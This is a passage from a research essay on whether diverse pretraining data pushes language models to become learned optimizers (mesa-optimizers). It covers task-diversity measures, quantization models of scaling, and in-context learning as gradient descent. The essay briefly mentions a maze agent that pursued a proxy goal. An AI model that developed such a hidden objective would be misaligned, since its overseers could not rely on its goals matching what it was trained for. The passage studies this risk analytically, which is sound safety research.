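| Pancake recipe | Usual ingredients, amounts and order of steps | Hardly |
| French quotation with an English translation | Vocabulary and grammar of both languages | A little |
| Emails about a used car | What each person wants, and how people usually bargain | Sometimes |
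| Chess game between strong players | Common patterns and the consequences of moves | Yes, though patterns go a long way |
| Last chapter of a detective novel | Which suspect fits the clues | Yes, for a few words |
| List of numbers with their prime factors | Trying possible divisors, or a better factoring method | Yes |
| List of random digits | Only that they are digits | No |

Counting topics or formats would treat these as seven equally important tasks. For the 2019 argument, the recipe and the random digits add variety but no reason to search. Even in the documents where search helps, it doesn't help predict most of the words. In the detective novel, the model needs grammar on every page but has to identify the murderer only once, since the name is easy to predict after the detective reveals it.

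### Why might so many tasks create so little pressure?

Pretraining applies the same loss to every document, and Brown and colleagues note that their objective "weights every token equally". Suppose the detective novel has 100,000 tokens and the model's average loss is 2 per token, for a total of 200,000. If there are five suspects and the model gives each the same probability, the murderer's name contributes log 5, or about 1.6, to that total. Solving the crime would therefore reduce the loss on the novel by less than a thousandth of one percent.

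Rare documents have the same problem on a larger scale. There are about 404 million ten-digit primes, so a model that guesses evenly among them has a loss of about 20 on the first factor of each product. If 1,000 such products appear in a trillion tokens of training text, learning to factor them would reduce the total loss by at most about 20,000. Predicting commas slightly better might reduce the loss by only 0.0001 per token, but over a trillion tokens that comes to 100 million. That is 5,000 times as much, so gradient descent would push the model toward better comma prediction far more strongly than toward factoring.

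This differs significantly from the 2019 equation, which divides tuning equally among instances. Pretraining can devote almost no tuning to a rare task and still reach a low average loss. The average is also a poor measure of performance on any particular task. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) point out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that a large model's loss on broad training data is predictable, but its specific abilities are hard to predict. This may be because a model learns many separate skills, roughly in order of how often each is useful.

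Many tasks that look different can also share one policy, in which case they add much less to *N*, the number of distinct policies. Radford and colleagues inspected GPT-2's answers to questions about documents and found that it often used simple rules, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the document. That rule works equally well for articles about football, chemistry or local politics. A thousand new topics might therefore give the model many more facts to store but barely increase *N*.

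But sharing can also favour search. If one routine for trying out possibilities helped with 10,000 tasks, each as rare as the list of primes and with the same saving, the total saving would be 200 million, twice that for the commas. This would fit Wentworth's case for general-purpose search. But if each task needs its own knowledge of the options and their consequences, as Shah's objection suggests, the model still has to do most of the learning separately for each task.

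Rare tasks probably also matter more as training continues. Once a model predicts common patterns about as well as it can, more of any further improvement has to come from unusual or difficult text. GPT-2 had not reached that stage, since Radford and colleagues found that even their largest model underfitted its training text. Later models have trained on far more text, which should help them learn more of the rare tasks. But more training also lets a model store more heuristics, so it doesn't clearly favour search.

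Evolution produced general-purpose optimizers, but it may have applied much stronger selection pressure for them than pretraining does. The forum post *why mesa optimization is less likely under gradient descent* estimates that a neuron in the human cortex fires about 240 million times over the 50 years in which a person could have children, while a neuron in a language model fires once per training example. Evolution could therefore reward brains for what they worked out over a lifetime, while pretraining rewards a model for a very short computation. The comparison is rough, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position in a document and can draw on results from earlier positions. The post considers mesa-optimization a more concrete possibility for o1, an OpenAI model trained to write out long chains of reasoning before it answers.

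## How can the task diversity of training data be measured?

Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that the pressure towards learned optimization grows with *N*, the number of instances that each need a completely distinct policy. They call their definition of *N* vague, but other researchers have developed many measures of training data diversity, usually to help choose data that produces better models. Some of these measures might correlate with *N*, though none was designed to.

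A measure of task diversity can be tested on a made-up collection of text, or corpus, of 1,000 addition questions, each worded differently. One question might be "What is 23 plus 48?", another might be about a girl with 23 marbles who finds 48 more, and others might involve shopping, football or cooking. The corpus looks varied, but one procedure (add the digits and carry) answers every question.

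The other corpus contains 1,000 mazes, each printed as a grid of the same two symbols and followed by its route as a string of letters. The mazes look almost the same, but each has a different route. A model could store all 1,000 routes or learn one search procedure that works for any maze. The 2019 equation compares stored behaviour with run-time optimization, so *N* has to count the policies a model would need if it didn't search. *N* should therefore be about 1 for the addition corpus and about 1,000 for the mazes.

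### Counting labels

The simplest measure is the number of labelled tasks, topics or sources. Radford and colleagues used it to describe earlier multitask systems.

The number of categories depends on which labels people choose. Labelling by setting would give the addition corpus dozens of categories and the maze corpus one, while labelling by type of problem would give each corpus one. Labelling every maze and every addition question separately would give each corpus 1,000.

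Labels can also be wrong. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) used Wikipedia topics as labels for sentences. They checked a sample of 750 sentences and found that about 18% were not about their topic. For example, one sentence was labelled "Prisons" because prisons use a hand-held metal detector, but it was about where the device's inventor went to university.

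Su and colleagues separate diversity into variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the data is spread across them) and disparity (how different the categories are from each other). *N* measures variety under the assumption that disparity is extreme, since tuning for one instance is supposed to be useless for all the others. A count of labels measures variety but not balance or disparity.

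*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2023) describes how ecologists account for the balance between species when they measure diversity. They take the exponential of the entropy of the species distribution, which gives an effective number of species. Ten equally common species have an effective number of 10. If one species makes up 91% of the population and the other nine make up 1% each, the effective number is only about 1.6. Applied to text, this measure gives little weight to rare tasks, as average loss does, but a model that has to handle ten tasks well may still need ten policies, even if nine of the tasks are rare.

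### Measuring distances between texts

Researchers can measure diversity without labels by converting each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and calculating how spread out the embeddings are. *Beyond Scale* (Miranda, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of this called the Task2Vec diversity coefficient. Its embeddings are based on which parts of a network are important for predicting a text, so the coefficient should reflect more than vocabulary.

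To calculate a dataset's diversity coefficient, researchers draw random batches of text from it. For each batch, they take a copy of GPT-2, retrain its last layer on the batch and measure how sensitive the network's predictions are to each weight. The sensitivity is the average squared gradient of the log probability of a predicted token. The list of sensitivities is the batch's embedding. The diversity coefficient is the average cosine distance between the embeddings of two random batches. This distance is 0 if the same weights matter in the same proportions for both batches, and 1 if no weight matters for both.

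| Dataset | Diversity coefficient |
|---|---|
| Nearly always the same token (reference minimum) | 0.053 |
| USPTO (US patents) | 0.158 |
| PubMed abstracts (medical research) | 0.168 |
| OpenWebText2 (web pages) | 0.222 |
| C4 (web pages) | 0.237 |
| The Pile (a mixture of many sources) | 0.246 |
| Random tokens (reference maximum) | 0.404 |

Web text has a higher diversity coefficient than patents, as one would expect, but random tokens have the highest. The best a model can do with random tokens is to give every token the same probability. That is a single policy, so *N* is 1 despite the high coefficient.

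The coefficient also depends on how the batches are put together. For a mixture of five parts of the Pile, it is 0.217 if each batch contains text from all five parts, but 0.294 if each batch comes from a single part. The coefficient for the addition corpus would also depend on whether each batch contained one wording or many, even though the arithmetic would be the same.

Miranda and colleagues also tested whether diversity improves training. They trained models from scratch on patents, on medical abstracts, or on an equal mixture of the two, which has a coefficient of 0.195. The models in each comparison were the same size and were trained on the same number of tokens. Loss on C4 and OpenWebText2 was lower when the training data was more diverse, and in the GPT-2 experiments the coefficient explained about 80% of the variation in loss on average. However, each comparison includes only three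 datasets, and the mixture may have lowered the loss only because it covered more of the subjects found on the web. The loss also doesn't show whether a model performs search.

*Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?* (Miranda, Yu and colleagues, 2023) is more relevant to the 2019 argument. It interprets the coefficient as approximating the effective number of tasks. It compares ordinary pretraining with MAML, a method that prepares a network's weights so that a few steps of gradient descent can adapt them to a new task, mostly on image-classification benchmarks. Pretraining did better on average when diversity was low, and MAML did better when diversity was high.

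The direction of this result fits the 2019 equation if adapting to a new task counts as run-time work. But the average differences were only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and GPT-2 models trained on web text showed no significant difference. The researchers also built in the adaptation method, so training did not have to produce an optimizer.

### The Vendi score

The average distance between texts is a poor way to count tasks, because it barely changes once there are many of them. Suppose a dataset has *m* equally common groups of texts, with a distance of 0 between texts in the same group and 1 between texts in different groups. Two random texts come from different groups with probability 1 − 1/*m*, so the average distance is 0.5 for two groups, 0.75 for four and 0.999 for 1,000. Going from 1,000 groups to 2,000 would raise it by only 0.0005.

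Friedman and Dieng designed the Vendi score to keep growing in proportion to the number of groups. For *n* items, the user first fills in a table *K* with the similarity of every pair, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. The eigenvalues of *K*/*n*, written λ₁ to λₙ, are never negative and add up to 1. They are roughly the shares of the data that belong to separate groups. The Vendi score is the exponential of their entropy:

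Vendi score = exp( − Σ λᵢ log λᵢ )

Take four items that form two identical pairs, with nothing in common between the pairs. The table is:

```
1  1  0  0
1  1  0  0
0  0  1  1
0  0  1  1
```

Dividing by 4 turns every 1 into 1/4. Each pair then has one eigenvalue of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 and one of 0, so the four eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0. The zeros add nothing to the entropy, which is log 2, so the Vendi score is exp(log 2) = 2, and the four items count as two. If items from different pairs had a similarity of 0.5 instead of 0, the eigenvalues would be 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, and the score would fall to about 1.75.

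The result depends on the similarity function. If similarity means shared wording, the addition corpus could score close to 1,000 and the mazes close to 1, the reverse of *N*. If instead two tasks have a similarity of 1 when the same policy can handle both without searching, and 0 otherwise, addition would score 1 and the mazes 1,000, as the 2019 argument requires. But assigning these similarities requires already knowing which tasks share a policy.

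The Vendi score also cannot exceed the number of items in the sample. If the similarities are dot products of embeddings, which makes the calculation much faster, the score cannot exceed the number of dimensions in the embedding either. With 384-dimensional embeddings, for example, the maximum score is 384, however large the sample.

Su and colleagues tested the Vendi score, average distance and 19 other embedding measures on simulated data and on sentences from Wikipedia. They created series of five datasets, each with 10,000 items, that differed in only one of variety, balance and disparity. For example, one series increased the number of topics from 10 to 50. They scored each measure by the correlation between its ranking of the five datasets and the correct ranking, where 1 means a perfect match.

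On Wikipedia sentences, Graph Entropy, which builds a graph from the embeddings and summarizes its structure, had the best average correlation, at 0.88. The Vendi score reached 0.77. No measure did well on all three components of diversity, and average distance did only about half as well as on the simulated data. Su and colleagues advise against using average distance and recommend Graph Entropy, followed by the Vendi score, when no single component matters most.

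Their advice counts against the diversity coefficient, which is an average distance. The evidence is indirect, because they used ordinary sentence embeddings instead of lists of weight sensitivities. The choice of embedding mattered considerably, and embeddings designed to capture writing style did not track topics at all. Embeddings designed to capture topics could also fail to track policies.

### Measures from artificial tasks

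Researchers who generate the training data themselves know exactly how many tasks it contains. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, studied models that see pairs of inputs and outputs and predict the next output. In each sequence, a hidden list of *d* numbers determines how the outputs depend on the inputs, apart from random noise. If training uses *k* different hidden lists, they measure task diversity as *k*/*d*.

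Dividing the number of training tasks by *d* shows how well they cover the space of possible tasks. If *d* is 120, then 60 training tasks give a ratio of 0.5. They can vary in at most 60 of the 120 independent directions, and a model can do well in training without being able to handle the rest. If *d* is 10, the same 60 tasks give a ratio of 6 and can easily cover every direction.

In this setting, *k* is close to *N* because each hidden list requires a different rule for predicting outputs, although similar lists require similar rules. Letey and colleagues found that as diversity increased, the error fell when the test tasks were similar to the training tasks, but sometimes rose when they were poorly matched.

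Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, separated variety in wording from variety in content, the same distinction that the addition corpus tests. They created 100 artificial facts, each linking one token to another, and 10 templates that generate the surrounding text. They measured diversity as the share of templates in which each fact appears, so they could vary the contexts of the facts without changing the number of facts to learn.

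Greater variety in templates made the small transformers slower to learn the facts in familiar templates. But when each fact appeared in very few templates, some models never learned to recall it in other templates, no matter how long they trained. Varied contexts seem to help a model separate a fact from its surroundings. If the same is true of arithmetic, the thousand wordings in the addition corpus could help a model learn one general procedure instead of separate rules for different phrasings. Variety in wording would then favour a more general policy without increasing the number of policies needed.

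These measures can't be applied directly to internet text, because nobody generated it from a known list of tasks. Even when a program generates the text, the number of tasks can depend on how someone writes the program. A program that generates the maze corpus could treat each maze as a separate task, giving 1,000 tasks, or treat maze-solving as one task with 1,000 inputs.

### Counting skills by how often they help

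Another approach estimates how many skills a model has learned from the way its loss falls. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that prediction depends on many separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. A model has either learned a given quantum or it hasn't, and it learns the most useful ones first. They also suppose that the frequency with which each quantum helps follows a power law:

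frequency of the *k*th quantum ∝ 1 / *k*^(α + 1)

If every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it helps, the remaining avoidable loss is proportional to the combined frequency of the quanta the network hasn't learned. After the network has learned *n* quanta, this frequency is roughly proportional to 1/*n*^α. This account of learning explains why loss falls smoothly as networks grow, even though they learn each skill suddenly.

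Michaud and colleagues measured an α of about 0.083 in the Pythia language models. With this value, the tenth quantum helps about a twelfth as often as the first. Doubling the number of quanta removes less than 6% of the avoidable loss, and halving that loss would take about 4,200 times as many quanta.

They first tested the idea on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to work out whether the sum of three particular bits in a long string was odd or even. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law. The networks learned most subtasks abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly.

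The evidence from real text is weaker. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that a small language model predicted well and grouped those that produced similar gradients. Many groups had an obvious common skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. Group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24, compared with the expected 1.08, and the uncertainty was at least 0.2. On most tokens, loss improved at several model sizes instead of dropping all at once, which fits their theory only if most predictions rely on many quanta. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

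Researchers still use the model. For example, *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a formula for how loss depends on model size when data is limited. But according to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps, although it can accurately predict how loss changes with model size.

Taken at face value, the quantization model predicts that more training on varied text keeps adding separate skills and that an optimizer never replaces them. This would fit the evidence of narrow rules inside language models. However, Michaud and colleagues don't claim that models contain no optimizers. Their definition of a quantum includes a module that implements an algorithm, so a search procedure could be one quantum among many.

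The maze corpus illustrates the ambiguity, since a model could learn either 1,000 quanta that each store one route or one search quantum that helps with every maze. The search quantum would be useful 1,000 times as often as any single route, so the model should learn it first if only frequency matters. But search would probably be much harder to learn.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, add difficulty to the model. They derive a priority for each quantum, under simplifying assumptions about gradient descent:

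priority = demand / conditional complexity

Demand is the share of examples that require the quantum. Conditional complexity is how hard the quantum is to learn, given what the network can already do. For instance, *x*⁸ may be much easier for a network to learn once it can square numbers, because it can apply squaring three times.

In the maze example, the search procedure has priority over storing a single route if search is less than 1,000 times as hard to learn, or less than *N* times as hard with *N* mazes. The 2019 equation sets a very similar threshold for each extra bit of run-time optimization. Conditional complexity also includes how well the gradient points towards the new skill, so it accounts for the possibility, raised by Hubinger and colleagues, that search is hard to reach by gradual improvement.

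Minniti and colleagues also show that counting tasks isn't enough to predict what a network will learn. In one experiment, simple tasks could serve as building blocks for more complex ones, and the researchers changed only how often each kind appeared. When the complex tasks appeared 1.1 times as often as the simple ones, the networks learned the simple tasks first and could build on them. When the complex tasks appeared five times as often, the networks learned most of the complex ones first, apparently by direct shortcuts.

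### Counting the distinctions that training rewards

The remaining approach is based on which differences between situations affect the next token, regardless of what the texts look like. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) calls the situation behind a text a world state. For an addition question, the world state could be the pair of numbers. A model may represent some world states in the same way, and a theorem in the paper gives the loss from merging them.

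Two world states are equivalent if they give the same probabilities for the next token in essentially every context that appears in training. All states equivalent to each other form an equivalence class. Suppose the training data depends on two numbers only through their sum. Then 23 and 48 are equivalent to 22 and 49, because both pairs sum to 71.

For a model that merges states into groups and otherwise predicts as well as possible, the loss has two parts:

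Lowest loss = H(*Y* | *C*, *W*) + average over contexts of Σ πₓ JSₓ

The first part is the uncertainty about the next token, *Y*, that remains even given both the context, *C*, and the world state, *W*, so no model can remove it. The second part is the excess loss from merging. Here πₓ is the probability of group *x*, and JSₓ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence of its members. This divergence measures how much worse predictions become when the model uses the group's average probabilities for every state in it.

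Suppose that a model merges two equally likely mazes, and the correct first move is left in one and right in the other. Its best prediction gives each move a probability of 50%, so its excess loss on that token is log 2, or about 0.69. If left had a probability of 80% in one maze and 60% in the other, the excess would be about 0.024. If left had the same probability in both mazes in every training context, the excess would be zero.

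The excess loss therefore disappears only if the model never merges states from different classes. The simplest model with no excess loss keeps the classes separate and drops every other distinction. If training favors even simpler models, the model tends to first drop the distinctions that reduce the loss least, so it may lose those that matter only in rare documents.

Adding tasks can split a class but never merge two classes. For example, if some questions are about whether the first number is odd, a model has to distinguish the pair 23 and 48 from the pair 22 and 49. In a calculation based on translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and the *Communist Manifesto*, with languages as the world states, Dalla Riva found that the number of classes grew from one to five as more contexts were included. However, the theorem is about the lowest achievable loss, not what gradient descent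 finds, and the accompanying experiments used very small models.

The number of classes reflects how many different answers a corpus has, not how many different policies, though it seems a promising substitute for *N* because it doesn't increase when only the wording changes. If the addition questions use two-digit numbers, the possible sums run from 20 to 198, which gives 179 classes, while the maze corpus has 1,000, one for each route. With three-digit numbers, there would be 1,799 classes, so the addition corpus would look more diverse than the mazes even though the same procedure still solves every addition question.

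The theorem also can't be used to tell storage from search, because a model that stores 1,000 routes and a model that works them out make the same distinctions between mazes, and both can have zero excess loss.

### What would a suitable measure have to count?

A measure suited to the 2019 argument would count the separate rules, *N*, that a model would need to store to perform well without searching. Rewording a question shouldn't increase *N* if the same rule still works, and neither should a new answer that the rule already produces. A search procedure that works for all the mazes shouldn't reduce *N* to 1, because *N* is meant to measure how much such a procedure would save.

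Transfer experiments might come closer to measuring task diversity than any measure of the text itself. A researcher could train a model on some of the tasks and see how much less training it then needs for the others. After training on 900 wordings of addition, a model should need very little training on the remaining 100. A model that has memorized routes through 999 mazes would need just as much training on the last maze as it would have without them. But a model that has learned to search would also transfer well, so the researcher would have to rule out search before concluding that *N* is small.

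The answer would also depend on how well the model has to perform. If most exits are at the bottom right, a single rule that favours moves down and to the right might get many moves correct in all 1,000 mazes, but a model that has to get every move right needs much more.

The value of *N* would even depend on the network. A fixed procedure can solve a maze without loops by repeatedly blocking off dead ends until only the route from start to exit remains, without comparing any routes. A network with enough layers to run this procedure could handle every maze with one policy and no search, so *N* would be 1, while a network with too few layers might have to store all 1,000 routes. No measure of the text alone could give the right *N* for both networks.

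## Is in-context learning the optimization that the argument predicts?

According to the 2019 argument, varied training should make a model work out more at run time and rely less on what is stored in its weights. In-context learning looks like an example. In the 2020 discussion of GPT-3, Hubinger gave a simple reason to expect it. Training changes the weights only after the model has finished an episode, so the model itself has to do any learning required during the episode. The same is true when a language model is predicting a document.

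But a model can learn from a prompt in many ways, and only some of them involve optimization. Researchers have worked out the details of this learning mainly in very small networks.

### How can a forward pass fit a model to the prompt?

Von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers on sequences in which each item is a list of numbers. In the simplest version, a hidden matrix turns each item into the next, with some noise added. Each sequence has a new matrix, to mimic the variety of real text. Memorizing matrices therefore doesn't help, and the network has to work out the current one from earlier items in the sequence.

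A made-up sequence of single numbers illustrates what the researchers think happens inside the network. Suppose the network has seen 8, 4 and 2 and has to predict the next number. Each number is half the one before, so the answer is 1.

The network first needs training examples, which are the pairs 8 → 4 and 4 → 2. Each position in a transformer starts with only its own item, so an early layer has to copy over the previous item to form these pairs. The trained networks learned to do this. A simple probe (an auxiliary model that reads a network's internal activity) could recover the previous item almost perfectly from the first layer's output.

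The pairs define a loss for this particular prompt. If *w* is the multiplier that the network is looking for, the loss is:

L(*w*) = ½(4 − 8*w*)² + ½(2 − 4*w*)²

At *w* = 0, the loss is 10 and its slope is −(8 × 4 + 4 × 2) = −40. A gradient step of size 0.01 moves *w* to 0.4, which reduces the loss to 0.4 and gives a prediction of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. A second step moves *w* to 0.48, for a prediction of 0.96.

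A single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the attention in ordinary transformers, can make the same prediction without ever writing down *w*. It multiplies the current number by the first number in each pair, uses the result to weight the second number, and adds everything up:

0.01 × [4 × (8 × 2) + 2 × (4 × 2)] = 0.8

Von Oswald and colleagues proved that this also works for lists of numbers and matrices. They then trained one-layer linear networks, giving them the pairs directly, and found that the networks had learned almost exactly this calculation. The weights had the pattern given in the proof.

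In deeper networks, repeating the same step in every layer is slow because each position can only use the items before it. The researchers found a better method, in which the layers gradually rescale the current item so that a gradient step gets closer to the best answer. In the example, rescaling means dividing the current number by 8² + 4² = 80. A single step of size 1 then gives 40 × 2/80 = 1, the correct answer. When the items are lists of numbers, the network has to invert a matrix instead of dividing, and each extra layer improves its approximation of the inverse.

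Networks with six linear layers predicted almost exactly as well as six steps of this method. The researchers had tuned the method to predict as well as possible, not to imitate the networks, so the match is fairly good evidence that the networks use it.

### What is known, and what is conjecture?

The evidence gets weaker as the networks become more realistic:

| Network | Evidence | What it supports |
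|---|---|---|
| One linear layer | The weights themselves, and a perfect fit to the outputs | One gradient step on a loss built from the prompt |
| Six linear layers | A formula with 16 numbers per attention head in place of 3,200, probes, and matching errors | Gradual fitting, with rescaling |
| Ordinary transformers with up to seven layers | Probes, replacement of single layers by linear ones, and matching errors | Probably a similar method |
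| Large language models | Heads that copy the previous token, and similar quirks when learning from examples | A conjecture |

The copying heads in the last row are weak evidence, because another method also starts with copying. An induction head finds an earlier item that resembles the current one and predicts what followed it. For example, if a story has mentioned "Ms Okafor", the head can predict "Okafor" the next time "Ms" appears. This is lookup and involves no fitting. Fitting works better than lookup on the synthetic sequences, especially when the items are long lists of numbers, but names in a story give a model nothing to fit.

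A more interesting shared quirk appeared when Von Oswald and colleagues gave their trained networks a new kind of prompt, a series of questions and answers that were each lists of numbers. The networks could learn from these examples, but at first their predictions briefly got worse, as sometimes happens with large language models. The copying step caused this in the trained networks. It pairs every item with the next one, including each answer with the following question, so the network also learns from these meaningless pairs.

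This is a very mild version of the problem with the maze agent that learned to seek red things. The network learned to fit each item to the next, which was right for every training sequence, and it kept doing this in cases where it was partly wrong. The researchers reduced the problem by training a separator token to put between the examples. They call their system a toy model of mesa-optimization and say that more work is needed on its relevance outside such controlled settings.

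### When does training produce this method?

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, proved that gradient descent finds the one-step method under certain conditions. They studied a single linear layer trained on sequences in which a hidden matrix determines each item from the one before, without noise. If the numbers in the first item are independent, average zero and aren't too prone to extreme values, training converges to a layer that takes one gradient step on the prompt's loss. The proof also assumes convenient starting weights.

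However, they also proved that the resulting network often predicts badly. For instance, if the first item comes from a normal distribution, the network can't recover the rule behind the sequence, however well it has been trained. In the example above, a step of size 0.01 works well for 8, 4, 2, but for 80, 40, 20 it gives a multiplier of 40 instead of 0.4, because a single step of fixed size suits sequences of only one scale. Deeper networks can correct for this by rescaling.

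Zheng and colleagues showed that, for other starting distributions, the trained layer generally doesn't perform plain gradient descent on this loss unless its weights are restricted. So even in one of the simplest transformers, whether training produces this method depends on details of the data.

It also depends on how many tasks the training data contains. As the urn experiments showed, small transformers tend to memorize a few tasks but learn a general method when there are many. Wurgaft and colleagues express the trade-off between loss and complexity roughly as follows, with α between 0 and 1:

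log odds of memorizing = *c* × (training steps)^(1−α) × (loss saved by memorizing) − (extra complexity of memorizing)

More training steps increase the first term, and more tasks increase the second. Wider networks had a smaller complexity penalty and memorized more, which suggests that larger models might need more variety before they use a general method.

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derive a similar pattern without fitting any parameters. In their version of the urn problem, each document comes from one of a fixed number of topics, and each topic has its own token frequencies. With 32 possible tokens and 512 topics, the model learns the general rule first because that requires estimating only about 1,000 numbers, compared with nearly 16,000 for all the topics. Once the training tokens greatly outnumber the topics' parameters, the model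 specializes and gets worse at new topics. One-block transformers followed this schedule closely.

They object to calling the specialized model "memorising", because it stores topics rather than documents and must still recognize the current topic from the prompt. Recognizing a topic takes few tokens, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of topics. Estimating the token frequencies of a new topic takes at least about as many tokens as there are in the vocabulary. A model that picks up a task from two or three examples may therefore be recognizing one it learned in training, a possibility that Brown and colleagues left open for GPT-3.

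The variety of the training tasks matters as well as their number. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers on tasks that each correspond to a direction in ten-dimensional space, and varied the maximum angle between these directions and a central one. When the maximum was below about 120 degrees, the models did well only on directions like those in training. Above that, they did about equally well on every direction, including unseen ones opposite the centre.

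In ten dimensions, a limit of 120 degrees already includes about 94% of all directions, so this result is less dramatic than it sounds. Still, it shows that thousands of similar tasks may not produce a fully general method. Since nobody can count the tasks in internet text, we can't use these results to predict whether a large language model would be general or specialized.

### Do pretrained language models do gradient descent in context?

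Researchers have proposed several other explanations for in-context learning. Zheng and colleagues list Bayesian inference over topics, kernel regression (averaging past answers, weighted by similarity) and faster optimization methods such as Newton's. Goddard and colleagues cite Fu and colleagues, who argue that transformers must be using second-order methods, which take the curvature of the loss into account, instead of gradient descent.

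In the example, Newton's method divides the slope of 40 by the curvature of 80 and reaches the correct multiplier, 0.5, in one step. Von Oswald and colleagues attribute the same division to deeper networks. For small networks, then, the two sides disagree more about how the layers carry out the division than about what they calculate.

The methods are also hard to tell apart by their predictions alone. Gradient descent reaches 0.4, 0.48 and 0.496, so after a few steps its predictions are nearly the same as Newton's. Any good method comes close to the best possible prediction when the prompt is long enough. Evidence about large models therefore has to come from their internal activity, or at least from settings where the methods give different answers.

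Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, looked for both kinds of evidence. They used hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes at random and influences what an observer sees. For example, a machine might switch between working well and working badly, while the observer sees only whether each part it makes passes inspection. To make the best prediction about the next part, the observer has to infer the machine's current state from earlier parts.

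They gave such sequences to 12 openly available language models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, without further training. Across 75 settings, the models' predictions generally approached the best possible ones as the sequences grew longer. But no single standard algorithm matched the models' predictions in every setting. The researchers confidently ruled out Baum–Welch, which repeatedly re-estimates the whole hidden process, because it did much better than the models on short sequences.

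The remaining candidates included n-gram predictors, which fit a rule for predicting the next symbol from the last few. To test the candidates, Dai and colleagues searched the activity of a model with 1.7 billion weights for the quantities that each algorithm would calculate. They then replaced that activity with values from a different sequence. If the model uses a quantity, its prediction should change to suit the other sequence.

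In one setting, the hidden state changed slowly and the observations were noisy, so a good prediction needed a long history. A probe could easily find the prediction that used only the last symbol, but changing that prediction had almost no effect on the model's output. The n-gram quantities had the strongest effect overall. In another model, with about 1 billion weights, a probe could find the ideal estimate of the hidden state, yet even replacing all the activity at a given layer and position didn't change the output as expected. These results are a good reason to be cautious about evidence from probes alone, including much of the evidence for the deeper networks in the table.

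Dai and colleagues conclude that the language models use "finite-window, gradient-descent-like approximations" instead of the best iterative method. Their evidence is stronger for the finite window than for gradient descent. Their interventions changed the predictions that a fitted n-gram rule would make, but their evidence about the fitted rule itself comes from a probe. Even if a model behaves as if it had fitted a rule, we can't conclude from that what steps it took to fit it. The sequences were also artificial and used at most eight symbols, so models might use other methods on ordinary text.

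### Is learning from a prompt a kind of search?

Even if large models fit small predictors to their prompts, it isn't obvious that they are optimizers in the sense that worried Hubinger and colleagues.

In the 2020 discussion, the agents that some people took for mesa-optimizers had a simple task. In each episode, an agent faced several slot machines with unknown payouts, and it learned to try them and then stick with the best one.

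Demski responded by separating mesa-search from mesa-control. A mesa-searcher considers possibilities and picks one by some criterion. A mesa-controller steers towards a result without necessarily comparing possibilities, as a thermostat does when it turns on the heating in a cold room. He had introduced the underlying distinction in an earlier essay, *Selection vs Control*, where he disagreed with the 2019 paper's definition, which counts only search as optimization. A controller may not represent its goal anywhere, so an observer might have to infer the goal from its behaviour.

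The slot-machine agent could be a controller. It can do well by keeping a tally for each machine and mostly playing the one with the best record, which takes no planning.

Rohin Shah went further and said the result was roughly zero evidence for a search algorithm in the weights. The best policy for slot machines with unknown payouts is to explore first and then exploit, so an agent trained on them should learn to do that. In his view, this is no different from a Pong-playing agent looking at the ball before moving its paddle. Both agents respond to what they observe, and people call only the slot-machine agent a learner because researchers have studied slot-machine problems as learning problems.

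Demski mostly agreed, and his own example illustrates the same point about prediction. In a place where rain tends to last for several days, a model that predicts the weather will expect more rain after one rainy day. This looks like learning from a single example, but it only requires knowing how the local weather behaves. If the patterns keep changing, the model has to adapt in more and more complicated ways. At some point, a general learning procedure may be easier to acquire than every specific pattern, but there is no sharp line where prediction turns into learning. Demski came to think that the evidence for mesa-optimization was slight, but he still expected the associated safety problems to be more common than he had previously thought.

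Shah's objection is convincing for most of the evidence about in-context learning. Improvement over the course of a prompt shows that a model uses the earlier text. Any good predictor would do that, including the counting rule for urns, which doesn't search.

The networks of von Oswald and colleagues are harder to classify, because the evidence concerns how they calculate their predictions. Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as optimization, so a network that performs it on a loss built from the prompt seems to qualify. But their definition also requires the system to represent its objective explicitly, and in the example the attention layer reaches 0.8 by multiplying and adding, without calculating the loss or trying out values of *w*. The deeper networks in effect solve a system of linear equations, which is much like Vendrov's example of a general method that isn't a search.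 Whether this counts as optimization depends largely on how one describes the arithmetic.

These networks don't seem to be controllers either, because their predictions don't affect the rest of a recorded sequence. Demski saw no reason to think a learner inside a text predictor would be less agentic than one inside a reinforcement-learning agent. That may be right about how the two learn, but the slot-machine agent uses what it learns to choose actions, while the sequence predictors use it only to predict. The loss they reduce also has the same form as the one they were trained on.

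In-context learning therefore supports the 2019 argument's prediction that variety shifts work to run time, but gives little support to the idea that this work will be a search for good actions. Of the three senses of learned optimization, the evidence supports learning from the prompt, very strongly in small networks and less clearly in pretrained language models. It supports search within a forward pass only if fitting a predictor counts as search. Nobody has shown that these networks compare possible outputs or plans. None of the experiments tested the third sense, which involves written reasoning.

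## Do language models run on many narrow heuristics?

If training on varied text favours general procedures over narrow rules, language models might learn a general procedure for arithmetic, such as column addition, which works for any two numbers. Researchers who traced how language models do arithmetic found something in between, a large collection of small rules that each narrow down the answer.

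### How a language model subtracts

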